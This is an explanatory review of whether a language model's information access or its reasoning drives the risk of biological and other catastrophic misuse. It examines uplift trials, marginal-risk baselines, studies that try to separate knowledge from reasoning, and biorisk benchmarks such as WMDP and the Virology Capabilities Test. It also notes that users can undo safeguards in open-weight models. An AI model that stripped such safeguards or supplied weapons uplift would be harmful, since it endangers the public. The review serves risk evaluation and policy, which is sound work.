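# Does information access or reasoning capability drive the risk of catastrophic misuse of language models?

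## What is being asked, and why does the answer matter?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, including scientific papers, textbooks and technical forums, and then answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Developers, governments and biosecurity researchers therefore worry about catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass harm, especially with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. Most of the research concerns biology. Researchers disagree about which property of a model would make it dangerous, and some doubt that models change the risk much.

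Some people attribute the risk to models' breadth of knowledge. A human specialist knows one or two subfields well, while a model has read something about nearly all of them. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, emphasizes this breadth. So does *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial in which novices worked on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours. It warns that a growing pool of people could reach "enough rare knowledge" to attempt misuse.

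Others think reasoning matters more. They argue that the relevant facts have been public for years, but that most people can't put them in order, notice a mistake and recover from it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leans this way. It expects reasoning models and agents (systems that take many steps on their own and use software tools) to help people through computational work that used to require specialist training. Few writers attribute the risk to only one of the two factors. Anthropic, for example, also stresses that a model, unlike a website, can help when something goes wrong in an unfamiliar process.

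Some sceptics think that a lack of information or reasoning ability is not what stops most would-be attackers. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, drawing on the history of weapons programmes, that the obstacles were acquiring tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down and is usually learned through practice or from a mentor) and coordinating many stages of work. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) add in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that obtaining information is only an early step in a long process. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree with the sceptics, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can put into words much of what success requires. Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the sceptics lump together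 skills a beginner picks up in weeks and judgment that takes years.

### Knowing the manual and finding the fault

Suppose someone buys an old industrial sewing machine at auction and finds that it skips stitches. The buyer has never repaired one.

Information access is how easily the buyer can get relevant facts and instructions, from whatever source. If a scan of the manual is online, the buyer already has a good deal of access. A language model can add to it through stored knowledge, by recalling the manual's contents from training, or through retrieval, by searching the web or reading a document when the buyer asks. The buyer gets the same page either way, but the developer has some control over stored knowledge, through the choice of training text, and much less over what a search will turn up.

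Now suppose that the manual lists five causes of skipped stitches and the buyer has ruled out all five. The machine skips only after twenty minutes of running, and only on thick cloth. A good mechanic would guess that a part expands as it warms, work out which parts matter under load, and think of a test to distinguish between the two most likely causes. The cause turns out to be a replacement part that the previous owner took from a different model, which no manual covers. Reasoning capability is the ability to combine facts, plan many steps, find errors and handle cases that no source describes.

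"Reasoning" here refers to what a system can do, whether or not it thinks. It is hard to separate from information, because the mechanic's guess depends on knowing that metal expands with heat. A model that had read thousands of repair forums might also recall another owner with the same mismatched part instead of diagnosing the fault, and the buyer could not tell which it had done.

### Uplift and the internet baseline

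Researchers call the help that a model gives *uplift*: how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. For a task that people either complete or fail, the usual measure is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = (success rate with model and internet) − (success rate with internet only)

The comparison with existing resources matters because people can already search the internet. If someone could have found a manual online in ten minutes, a chatbot that recites it saves them only ten minutes. Early work on biology skipped this comparison. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 exercise in which small groups of students without scientific training gathered alarming material from chatbots. No group tried the same task with a search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat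 creation* (2024) made measuring improvement over existing resources a design principle. Its record of participants' searches supported that choice, because relevant publications were easier to find on the open web than the researchers had expected.

Marginal risk is a related term for the same subtraction applied to society as a whole. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) examines the additional risk a model brings relative to a reference point, such as older technology. Its framework also counts existing defences and how easily new ones could follow, so a model might help individuals a good deal and still add little marginal risk if the defences are strong. The paper covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, but others have since applied the idea to models of every kind.

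*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests a gain, and the evidence does not always show one. A model's confident bad advice could leave a user worse off than a search engine would.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the reference point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world that has no modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. In an invented example, 10 buyers in 100 fix the machine with the web alone, and four successive models raise that number to 14, 18, 22 and 26. Each model adds only four buyers to the previous total, which looks minor, but the last model's total is sixteen higher than with the web alone. The choice of reference point matters in practice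 because some companies' policies let them relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports.

Uplift also leaves open where the help came from. Sixteen more repaired machines might mean that buyers found the right page sooner, or that the model diagnosed faults that no page covers. A crude formula shows how much turns on this. Let a repair succeed only if the buyer has the information (probability K), can work out what to do where the information runs out (R), and can carry it out by hand (H), so that

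P(success) = K × R × H

Suppose the web alone gives K = 0.9, R = 0.2 and H = 0.5, for a success rate of 9%. A model that supplies every missing fact raises K to 1 and the success rate to 10%, while a model that doubles R raises the success rate to 18%. But if the manual is out of print and K is only 0.3, the success rate starts at 3%. Supplying every missing fact then raises it to 10%, and doubling R raises it to only 6%. Whether information or reasoning matters more depends on which is scarce without the model.

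The sceptics are saying that H is tiny. If H is 0.02 and K is back at 0.9, doubling reasoning doubles the rate but still leaves it under 1%, though the increase would matter somewhat if many people were trying. The formula is too simple in one important respect. It treats the factors as independent, but a strong enough reasoner can reconstruct a missing page, and can perhaps talk a clumsy beginner through an adjustment.

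The results of real trials are ambiguous in the same way. In 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either language models or the internet alone, and overall success did not differ significantly between the groups. Some readers took this as confirmation that hands-on skill is the barrier, others as a sign that the models of mid-2025 were too weak to help. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This suggests that the models, and not only the participants' lack of hands-on skill, were responsible for some of the failures, though the researchers could not determine how many participants would have succeeded with better advice.

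### Where the framing came from

Much of this vocabulary goes back to a short article, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Sandbrink distinguished language models from biological design tools, his term for specialised systems that learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents. He expected language models to widen access, so that more people could do what a few already can. He expected design tools to raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm that anyone could cause, and to serve mainly sophisticated groups. Together, the two would put this greater harm within reach of more people. Sandbrink called most of this speculative and asked for studies that compare models with the internet.

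In Sandbrink's scheme, reasoning falls largely under "access", along with information, rather than under "ceiling". He listed four ways in which language models might lower barriers: teaching, planning, step-by-step help with troubleshooting, and eventually doing scientific work with little human input. Teaching depends mostly on information, while the other three depend progressively more on the model's ability to handle situations that nobody has written up. The present dispute is therefore about what in a language model widens access, which is one half of Sandbrink's scheme.

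OpenAI adopted the two categories in January 2024 under the names "increased access" and "increased novelty". It chose to test access to information first, reasoning that the core strength of the systems of the day was synthesising existing text. That was a fair description of GPT-4, but it soon became outdated.

### What reasoning models changed

In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Until then, models had improved mainly because developers made them larger and trained them on more text. Doing so tends to improve both recall and inference, so there was little need to decide which of the two drove the risk.

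New training methods have at least partly separated gains in reasoning from gains in stored knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) traced many of the biggest gains of the preceding year to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and to extra computing power used when the model answers. Neither requires a larger stock of text, and the model's stored knowledge stayed much the same while its reasoning improved. This kind of progress should have added a lot of risk if reasoning drives it, but little if stored knowledge does.

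Developers' next steps are suggestive, but they do not settle whether information access or reasoning capability drives the risk. During 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices towards biological weapons, and Google DeepMind did something similar after one of its models set off an early warning. All three acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind's model was a reasoning model, but the company cited the model's *technical knowledge* as the reason for concern.

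Sandbrink's two categories have also begun to overlap. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may add to the risk just by reducing the expertise needed to use existing specialised tools, even if it doesn't advance biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes agents that operate such tools for less skilled users, but notes that there is little research on how this affects overall risk.

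### What hangs on the answer

If stored knowledge is the main driver, developers can target it directly by leaving a subject out of the training text or blocking questions about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the exclusion of pathogen data among current safeguards, but warns that many safeguards of this kind lack thorough testing and that users can undo them in open-weight models. According to *BioTIER* (2026), developers deciding what to block either refuse broad categories of biology and lose useful science, or answer more freely and risk letting through the information that matters most for misuse.

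If reasoning is the main driver, developers can't remove the risk by taking a subject out of the training data. The ability to diagnose an unfamiliar fault is much the same in any subject, and developers build it largely with problems in mathematics, code and general science. Every general improvement in reasoning would then raise the risk somewhat, even if nobody made it with biology in mind. Protection would have to come from limits on who may use the strongest systems, or from controls in the physical world. Sandbrink was already recommending one such control in 2023, a legal requirement that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

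Ouagrham-Gormley would instead focus on export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, because these disrupt a group's attempts to build expertise and integrate the parts of a programme. She warns against regulating a technology based on worst-case scenarios.

The answer also affects how much risk to expect from the next model, and therefore where to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models already match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. Someone who thinks the risk depends mainly on knowledge could conclude that much of the increase has already happened, and that a new model trained on no additional biology is about as dangerous as the old one. Someone who thinks it depends mainly on reasoning would want to repeat the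 safety tests on the new model, even if all its additional training had been in mathematics.

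## Can a model's knowledge be separated from its reasoning?

Ordinary test scores do not separate a model's knowledge from its reasoning, so they cannot show whether a new model is more dangerous because it knows more or because it reasons better. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong may have failed to recall a formula, or may have recalled it and misapplied it, but it scores zero in both cases. Right answers are also ambiguous, since the model may be recalling a similar worked solution instead of working out the answer.

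Knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate in medical tests. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical test sets into those that need several steps of reasoning and those that mainly need recall. Only 32.8% fell into the reasoning group, so a model could do well on these tests largely from memory. Models tended to do worse on the reasoning questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, got 44.8% of them right, against 56.9% of the knowledge questions. But the classifier, which agreed with experts' labels 81% of the time, labels the question, not how a model answers it. A model might remember the case that a "reasoning" question describes, or fail the question because it needs a rarer fact.

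*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) goes to the other extreme and uses purely symbolic problems, with no meaningful names or context, so nothing a model has learned about the world should help. This isolates reasoning fairly well, but scientific work consists of reasoning about particular facts, and a model that is good at abstract proofs might still be poor at that.

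### Same logic, different facts

*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tries to hold the reasoning constant and change only the facts. Its test consists of 144 pairs of science problems. In one pair, the physics problem gives the amount, temperature and volume of a gas and asks for its pressure, while the chemistry problem gives the concentration and strength of an acid and asks for the pH. Both require the solver to recall a formula, substitute the numbers and compute, but the formulas are unrelated. If a model solves one problem and fails the other, *ISOSCI* attributes the difference to knowledge, since the logic is supposed to be the same.

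The researchers took most of the original problems from existing science tests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write partner problems in a different field. Three language models then rated 429 candidate pairs on criteria that included whether the two problems shared the same logic and required different knowledge. About half passed, and they kept 144.

They used these pairs for five comparisons of models with and without reasoning. In two, they switched a single model's reasoning mode on and off. In the other three, they compared a reasoning model with a standard one from the same family or developer, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which differ in more than reasoning.

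A *gain* is a problem that the reasoning version solves and the standard version fails. Let k_s be the number of pairs with a gain on the original problem only, k_t the number with a gain on the partner only, and k_b the number with a gain on both. The researchers define a ratio:

p_know = (k_s + k_t) / (k_s + k_t + k_b)

Better logic should help with both problems in a pair, while better access to a particular fact should help with only one. Over the five comparisons, 63 of 69 gains (91.3%) were on only one problem (k_s = 41, k_t = 22) and so counted as knowledge-dependent, while 6 were on both (k_b = 6). Switching reasoning on changed overall accuracy by less than five percentage points in every field. The researchers conclude that on short science problems, reasoning mode mainly helps a model retrieve facts. If they are right, much of the apparent progress in reasoning is progress in information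 access.

### What the ratio would be by chance

The ratio is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that gains fall on problems at random, each with probability g, whatever happens to the partner. A pair then has exactly one gain with probability 2g(1 − g) and two gains with probability g², so the expected ratio is

2g(1 − g) / (2g(1 − g) + g²) = 2(1 − g) / (2 − g)

At g = 0.1 this is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as gains become rarer. We should therefore expect a high ratio when gains are rare, whether the gains come from knowledge, reasoning or luck.

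Gains in IsoSci were rarer still, at 75 in 1,440 opportunities, or about 5%. If gains had occurred at random at the rates in the five comparisons, the ratio would have been about 97%, with two or three double gains. The researchers found six. Improvements therefore came in matched pairs slightly more often, if anything, than chance would predict. This is only weak evidence of better logic, especially because four of the six double gains came from a single comparison.

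Chance could well explain these results. With reasoning turned on, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed without reasoning, but missed 20 it had solved. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Such nearly equal gains and losses suggest that a few answers change simply because the model produces different text.

The ratio is also biased towards knowledge by design. A double gain can occur only if the standard version fails both problems in a pair. Gemini in standard mode solved 62% of the problems, so when it failed one, it had often solved the other. In such pairs, any improvement in its logic would appear on only one problem, and the ratio would count it as knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues partly concede this point by calling the ratio an upper bound.

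The paired problems also don't always match. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) notes that definitions of matching problems differ, and that problems that look alike to an expert may not look alike to a novice. In one of IsoSci's published pairs, one problem gives two pipe diameters, which the solver has to square, while the other gives areas and so needs one step fewer. In another pair, the answer key is wrong. It repeats the original problem's answer of 0.6247 for the partner, whose answer should be about 0.88, so correct reasoning about that pair can never be scored as a double gain.

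The comparison of modes also has problems. The prompt asked models to think step by step in both modes, so switching reasoning "off" reduced it but didn't eliminate it. About 23% of the calls across all the tests in the study gave no usable answer, mostly because long responses ran into a length limit. Oddly, o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 19 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but lost to it by 25 points on IsoSci. The researchers infer that conclusions about reasoning models depend on the choice of test. But o3-mini also scored 65% on GPQA's physics questions and only 44% on easier physics questions from another test, which could mean the software misread some of its answers.

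Even a flawless version of IsoSci would provide little evidence about long tasks, because its problems take three to five steps and the researchers exclude long derivations, hypothesis generation and open-ended work. People who worry about reasoning are mostly concerned with planning and troubleshooting, and with stronger models than the ones tested, which all date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Reasoning as a way of remembering

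Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide better support for the idea that reasoning helps models retrieve facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse (for example, naming the band that played its first show at a certain club, instead of the club where the band played its first show).

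The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped particularly with obscure facts, because the strongest models had stored them almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less reliably.

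Reasoning can help a model answer factual questions even when there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons. The first is extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think" repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The second is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal outright, but it succeeded after listing the kings, and also with reasoning off when the researchers supplied the rest of the list. Recalling false facts lowers accuracy. On the same set of questions, the model answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were right, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Part of that gap arises because harder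 questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

The effect of reasoning on recall varies. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall slightly, by about one point for one model, and did not improve their mathematics. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested whether models can recall all the accounts of a matter when those accounts differ. It found that reasoning helped some models substantially, but in other cases led a model to settle on one account and leave out the other. Size mattered more consistently. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers 5.5% of the time on average, while the best model with over a trillion did so 52.4% of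 the time.

These results complicate the claim that reasoning models improved while their stored knowledge stayed much the same. Even if a model's stored knowledge does not change, switching reasoning on lets a user get more of it out, which raises K as well as R in the formula K × R × H. Comparing one model with and without its reasoning mode therefore cannot, by itself, show that reasoning in the narrower sense made the difference.

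### Handing the model the facts

A cleaner test is to give a model the relevant facts and see what it still gets wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with two small open-weight models in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They extracted general facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on science questions and checked that the facts did not give away the answers. DeepSeek-R1 is a much stronger reasoning model than the two they tested. They also trained versions of the small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, which should improve reasoning without adding much scientific knowledge.

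Putting the two changes together gives a two-by-two comparison. For the small Qwen model, the scores on GPQA were:

| | With facts from its own reasoning | With facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| After training on mathematics | 39.5% | 53.5% |

Better facts added 13 or 14 points, and training on mathematics added 5 or 6. Each gain was about the same size with or without the other. On LabBench, a set of biology research questions, the facts added about 10 points and the mathematics training produced no measurable gain. On this evidence, a lack of the right facts limits small models more than weak reasoning does.

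Li and colleagues qualify that conclusion themselves. DeepSeek-R1 chose those facts while trying to solve the same question, and choosing them is part of solving it. A further experiment supports this point. The standard Qwen model and its mathematics-trained version did about equally well (82.5% and 81.5%) when the researchers asked them directly about the facts that the trained version had used on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects. But when the researchers gave those facts to the standard model, its score on the test rose from 59.0% to 63.7%. Training on mathematics had apparently made the model better at selecting relevant facts from those it already had. Whether that skill counts as knowledge or reasoning depends partly on how the terms are defined.

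The same researchers also collected 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little reasoning and right with a lot. Human reviewers examined a sample and attributed 90% of the wrong answers to poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on these questions, compared with 3 points on the full collection. The selection method favours this result because it picks questions where more reasoning helped related models. Still, the result shows that reasoning can help much more on the hardest problems than it does on average.

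### Is there a boundary inside the model?

If knowledge and reasoning occupied different parts of a model, researchers could separate them without clever test design. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a partial separation. They edited a 7-billion-parameter model so that it could no longer recite most of the text it had memorised, then tested its other abilities. The model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with the source text, but only 74–86% on factual questions answered from memory. Its recall of rare facts declined much more than its recall of common ones.

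Arithmetic did worst of the ordinary skills, falling to 66–74%. In one example, the edited model followed the same steps as before and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model seems to have handled addition, which is usually classed as reasoning, more like a memorised fact. The result offers some hope to developers who want to leave dangerous facts out of a model and keep its general abilities, but it also suggests that some of those abilities depend on what looks like memory.

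*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats knowledge and reasoning as ends of a continuum. It defines reasoning by how much a model has to transform information to reach an answer, and classifies 24 tests by whether they demand more knowledge or more reasoning. Across 16 open-weight models, a prompt to think step by step raised the average reasoning score in 14 models and the average knowledge score in 9. Larger models in a family reliably had higher knowledge scores, while their reasoning scores rose less steadily. The step-by-step results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of IsoSci, because writing out reasoning helped mainly on the reasoning tests.

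The researchers also looked for signs of the difference in models' internal activity. On two knowledge tests, a simple classifier could often identify the right answer from that activity before the model had written anything. On two reasoning tests, it did little better than chance for two of the three models. Another apparent signal depended heavily on how each question ended, and its ordering of the tests changed a good deal in a control where every question ended with the same word. Wang and colleagues claim only that their findings are associations.

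Another reason to distrust scores on reasoning tests is that the models tested evidently recognised some answers they could not derive. Most models' accuracy dropped sharply when the right option was removed from multiple-choice questions and "none of the above" became the correct answer. Step-by-step prompting reduced the drop in some cases but did not eliminate it.

### When each factor needs the other

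Suppose that better experiments did separate knowledge from reasoning perfectly. The question of which matters more might still have no single answer. Consider a difficult task with these invented success rates:

| | Without the reasoning | With the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the knowledge | 2% | 4% |
| With the knowledge | 4% | 20% |

Knowledge adds 2 points for someone who lacks the reasoning and 16 points for someone who has it. Reasoning also adds more for someone who has the knowledge, so the two factors are complements.

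Someone who starts with neither knowledge nor reasoning and gets both gains 18 points, and there is no natural way to divide that gain between the two. Taking either factor away from a person with both removes 16 points, so we could credit each with 16 of the 18. But giving either one to a person with neither adds only 2 points, so we could equally credit each with 2. Averaging over the two orders in which the factors might arrive gives an even split, because each adds 2 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, for an average of 9. The two averages add up to 18, but no one in the example gains or loses 9 points from either factor.

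Geneticists met the same difficulty in arguments over nature and nurture. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. Each man's bricks can be counted if both lay them, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin also points out that the measured effect of one cause depends on how common the other is in the population under study.

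Suppose that 90% of the people who might attempt the invented task already have the knowledge, because it is on the open web, and 10% have the reasoning. Reasoning then adds 14.6 points on average (0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 2), while knowledge adds 3.4 (0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 2). The ranking could reverse in a population of skilled scientists who lack some specialised facts, even though the task and the table are the same.

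In the results from Li and colleagues, the gains from better facts and better reasoning roughly added up, but those were single exam questions. Harmful projects have many stages, and a failure at any stage ruins the whole, so factors that simply add up on one question can become complements over a long task. If a task had five stages in a row, and the GPQA scores were the chances of getting through each one, the chance of completing all five would be about 0.5% with neither improvement, 2.3% with better facts, 1.0% with better reasoning and 4.4% with both. Better reasoning would add about half a percentage point on its own and about 2 points once the facts were in place.

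Knowledge and reasoning can also partly replace each other, as when a strong reasoner reconstructs a missing fact. In that case, whichever is added first contributes more. Either way, a claim that one of them drives the risk is incomplete unless it specifies who is attempting what and what they already have. Researchers can answer the narrower question of how much a particular improvement helps a particular group of people.

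## What do tests of dual-use knowledge measure?

Developers rely heavily on question-and-answer tests to judge whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers used WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test most often. All three cover knowledge that is at least partly dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Some of their questions require only a textbook fact, while others require explaining why an experiment failed.

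### Facts that stand in for dangerous ones

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is the most straightforward test of stored knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The set has since shrunk from the 4,157 questions in that paper to 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026).

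A public test of dangerous facts would spread them, so the test's developers chose facts that lead up to dangerous knowledge, are closely related to it or form a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The developers also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the public ones were a fair substitute. Two open-weight models scored about the same on both sets. This is decent evidence that a model's knowledge of the harmless facts tracks its knowledge of the sensitive ones, but it can't show how much either would help an attacker.

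Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that one with a high score "may still lack the reasoning ability to combine the knowledge".

The cybersecurity questions are less purely factual than the biology ones, since some require a model to interpret program code or network data. The open-weight model Yi-34B scored 76.3% on biology and 45.8% on cybersecurity. The extra reasoning these questions require may explain some of that gap, though the model's training data may also have included less about cybersecurity.

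### Faults in experiments

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broader set of biology research tasks. *K-Bench* (2026) describes it as covering reasoning about the literature, understanding protocols (the written procedures for experiments), manipulating genetic sequences and interpreting figures. Its ProtocolQA section uses published protocols with errors added. Each question describes the result of following the faulty version and asks how to fix the protocol.

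Ho and Berg doubt that the invented errors resemble real ones, even though finding them looks like diagnosis. They also point out that a would-be attacker could obtain the correct protocol. Anyone who has the original can find the error by comparing the two texts, and a model that has memorised it could do the same without understanding why the step matters. According to *K-Bench*, a newer test called BenchBench-Protocol avoids invented errors by building its questions from edits that scientists had made to published protocols.

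The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder and closer to the work that worries biosecurity researchers. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind it, describes it as 322 questions on practical virology that emphasise troubleshooting and tacit and visual knowledge. It covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out overtly hazardous material. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's. Each question presents a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

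SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to provide a human baseline. They could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities, but averaged only 22.1%. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in those specialities.

These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Suppose every question had six statements and someone had an independent probability q of judging each one correctly. Their expected score would be q⁶. The experts' 22.1% would then correspond to judging 78% of individual statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to 87%. These figures are rough, because real questions vary in length and their statements are related, but o3's lead over the experts was probably smaller on individual statements than in the published scores.

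OpenAI also uses two tests of its own. The first has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The second is TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had personally used. They had to significantly alter at least several steps of any protocol that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, each describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. Twelve other experts took the test to set a baseline.

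### The newest scores, and which tests are saturated

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives results for four of these troubleshooting tests:

| Test | Form of answer | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
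| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One of four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The expert mark is roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert, except on the tacit-knowledge test, where it is the score that experts' most common answers would earn. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI rewrote 108 of the original multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

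OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dual-use questions, so the last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on the model's score. This raises the score most on the tacit-knowledge test, where GPT-6 Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly (86%), which suggests that it would exceed the experts' score if it answered every question. However, the refused questions may be harder.

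Scores had risen steeply before that. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between late 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of biology questions. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled over that period. Ho and Berg combined Justen's data with developers' reports and a 2025 benchmarking report by Dev and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The RAND report supplied an expert baseline for WMDP's biology questions. Ho and Berg found that models were mostly below expert level in early 2023 and clearly above it on most public tests two years later.

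Whether a test is saturated depends on the definition. Anthropic described the VCT as saturated in 2025 because a model had scored above the expert baseline. Ho and Berg objected that the best score was still under 44%, so models had plenty of room to improve. They used the word only for tests on which models could hardly score any higher, and they considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated in this sense.

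Later results support them. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT in April 2026 and, according to SecureBio, outperformed every expert who had taken the test. It was the second model to do so, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model about 54%, and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher. The two organisations ran their tests separately, so a difference of a point or two means little. But progress has clearly been slower than up to 2025.

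A test can also stop being useful while scores are still well below 100%, because some questions have wrong or disputed answers. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and the tacit-knowledge test may already have reached it. It is considering retiring both. Ho and Berg note that the VCT's questions are so specialised that they are reaching the limits of what experts agree on.

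Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, another RAND report, looked at saturation question by question. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b with probability

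P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The information that one answer gives about ability is a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of being right, and less than a fifth as large when the chance is 95%. A question that every recent model answers correctly therefore reveals almost nothing about which is the most capable, however alarming its subject. The RAND researchers found that many questions had reached that point. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, at least in theory, matter more to real-world risk.

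### Right answers without the question

Multiple-choice scores can also be high for reasons that have little to do with biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had reported 42% for the same strategy, and also found that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct. Gemma, a small Google model, tended to choose that option whatever the other answers were, even when the researchers moved it to the top of the list, where it makes no sense.

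The same researchers then removed the text of the questions and left only the answer options. Gemma had answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. Without the text, it still answered 39 of them correctly in every order.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the exercise with three larger open-weight models, which scored between 50% and 55% on WMDP's biology part without seeing any questions. All three chose the right answer on the same 405 of the 1,273 items (32%). If their successes had been independent, we would expect about 179 such items (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so the models evidently responded to much the same cues. They probably did not all memorise the answers, because the reported training data for one of them, Llama 3.3, ended before WMDP came out.

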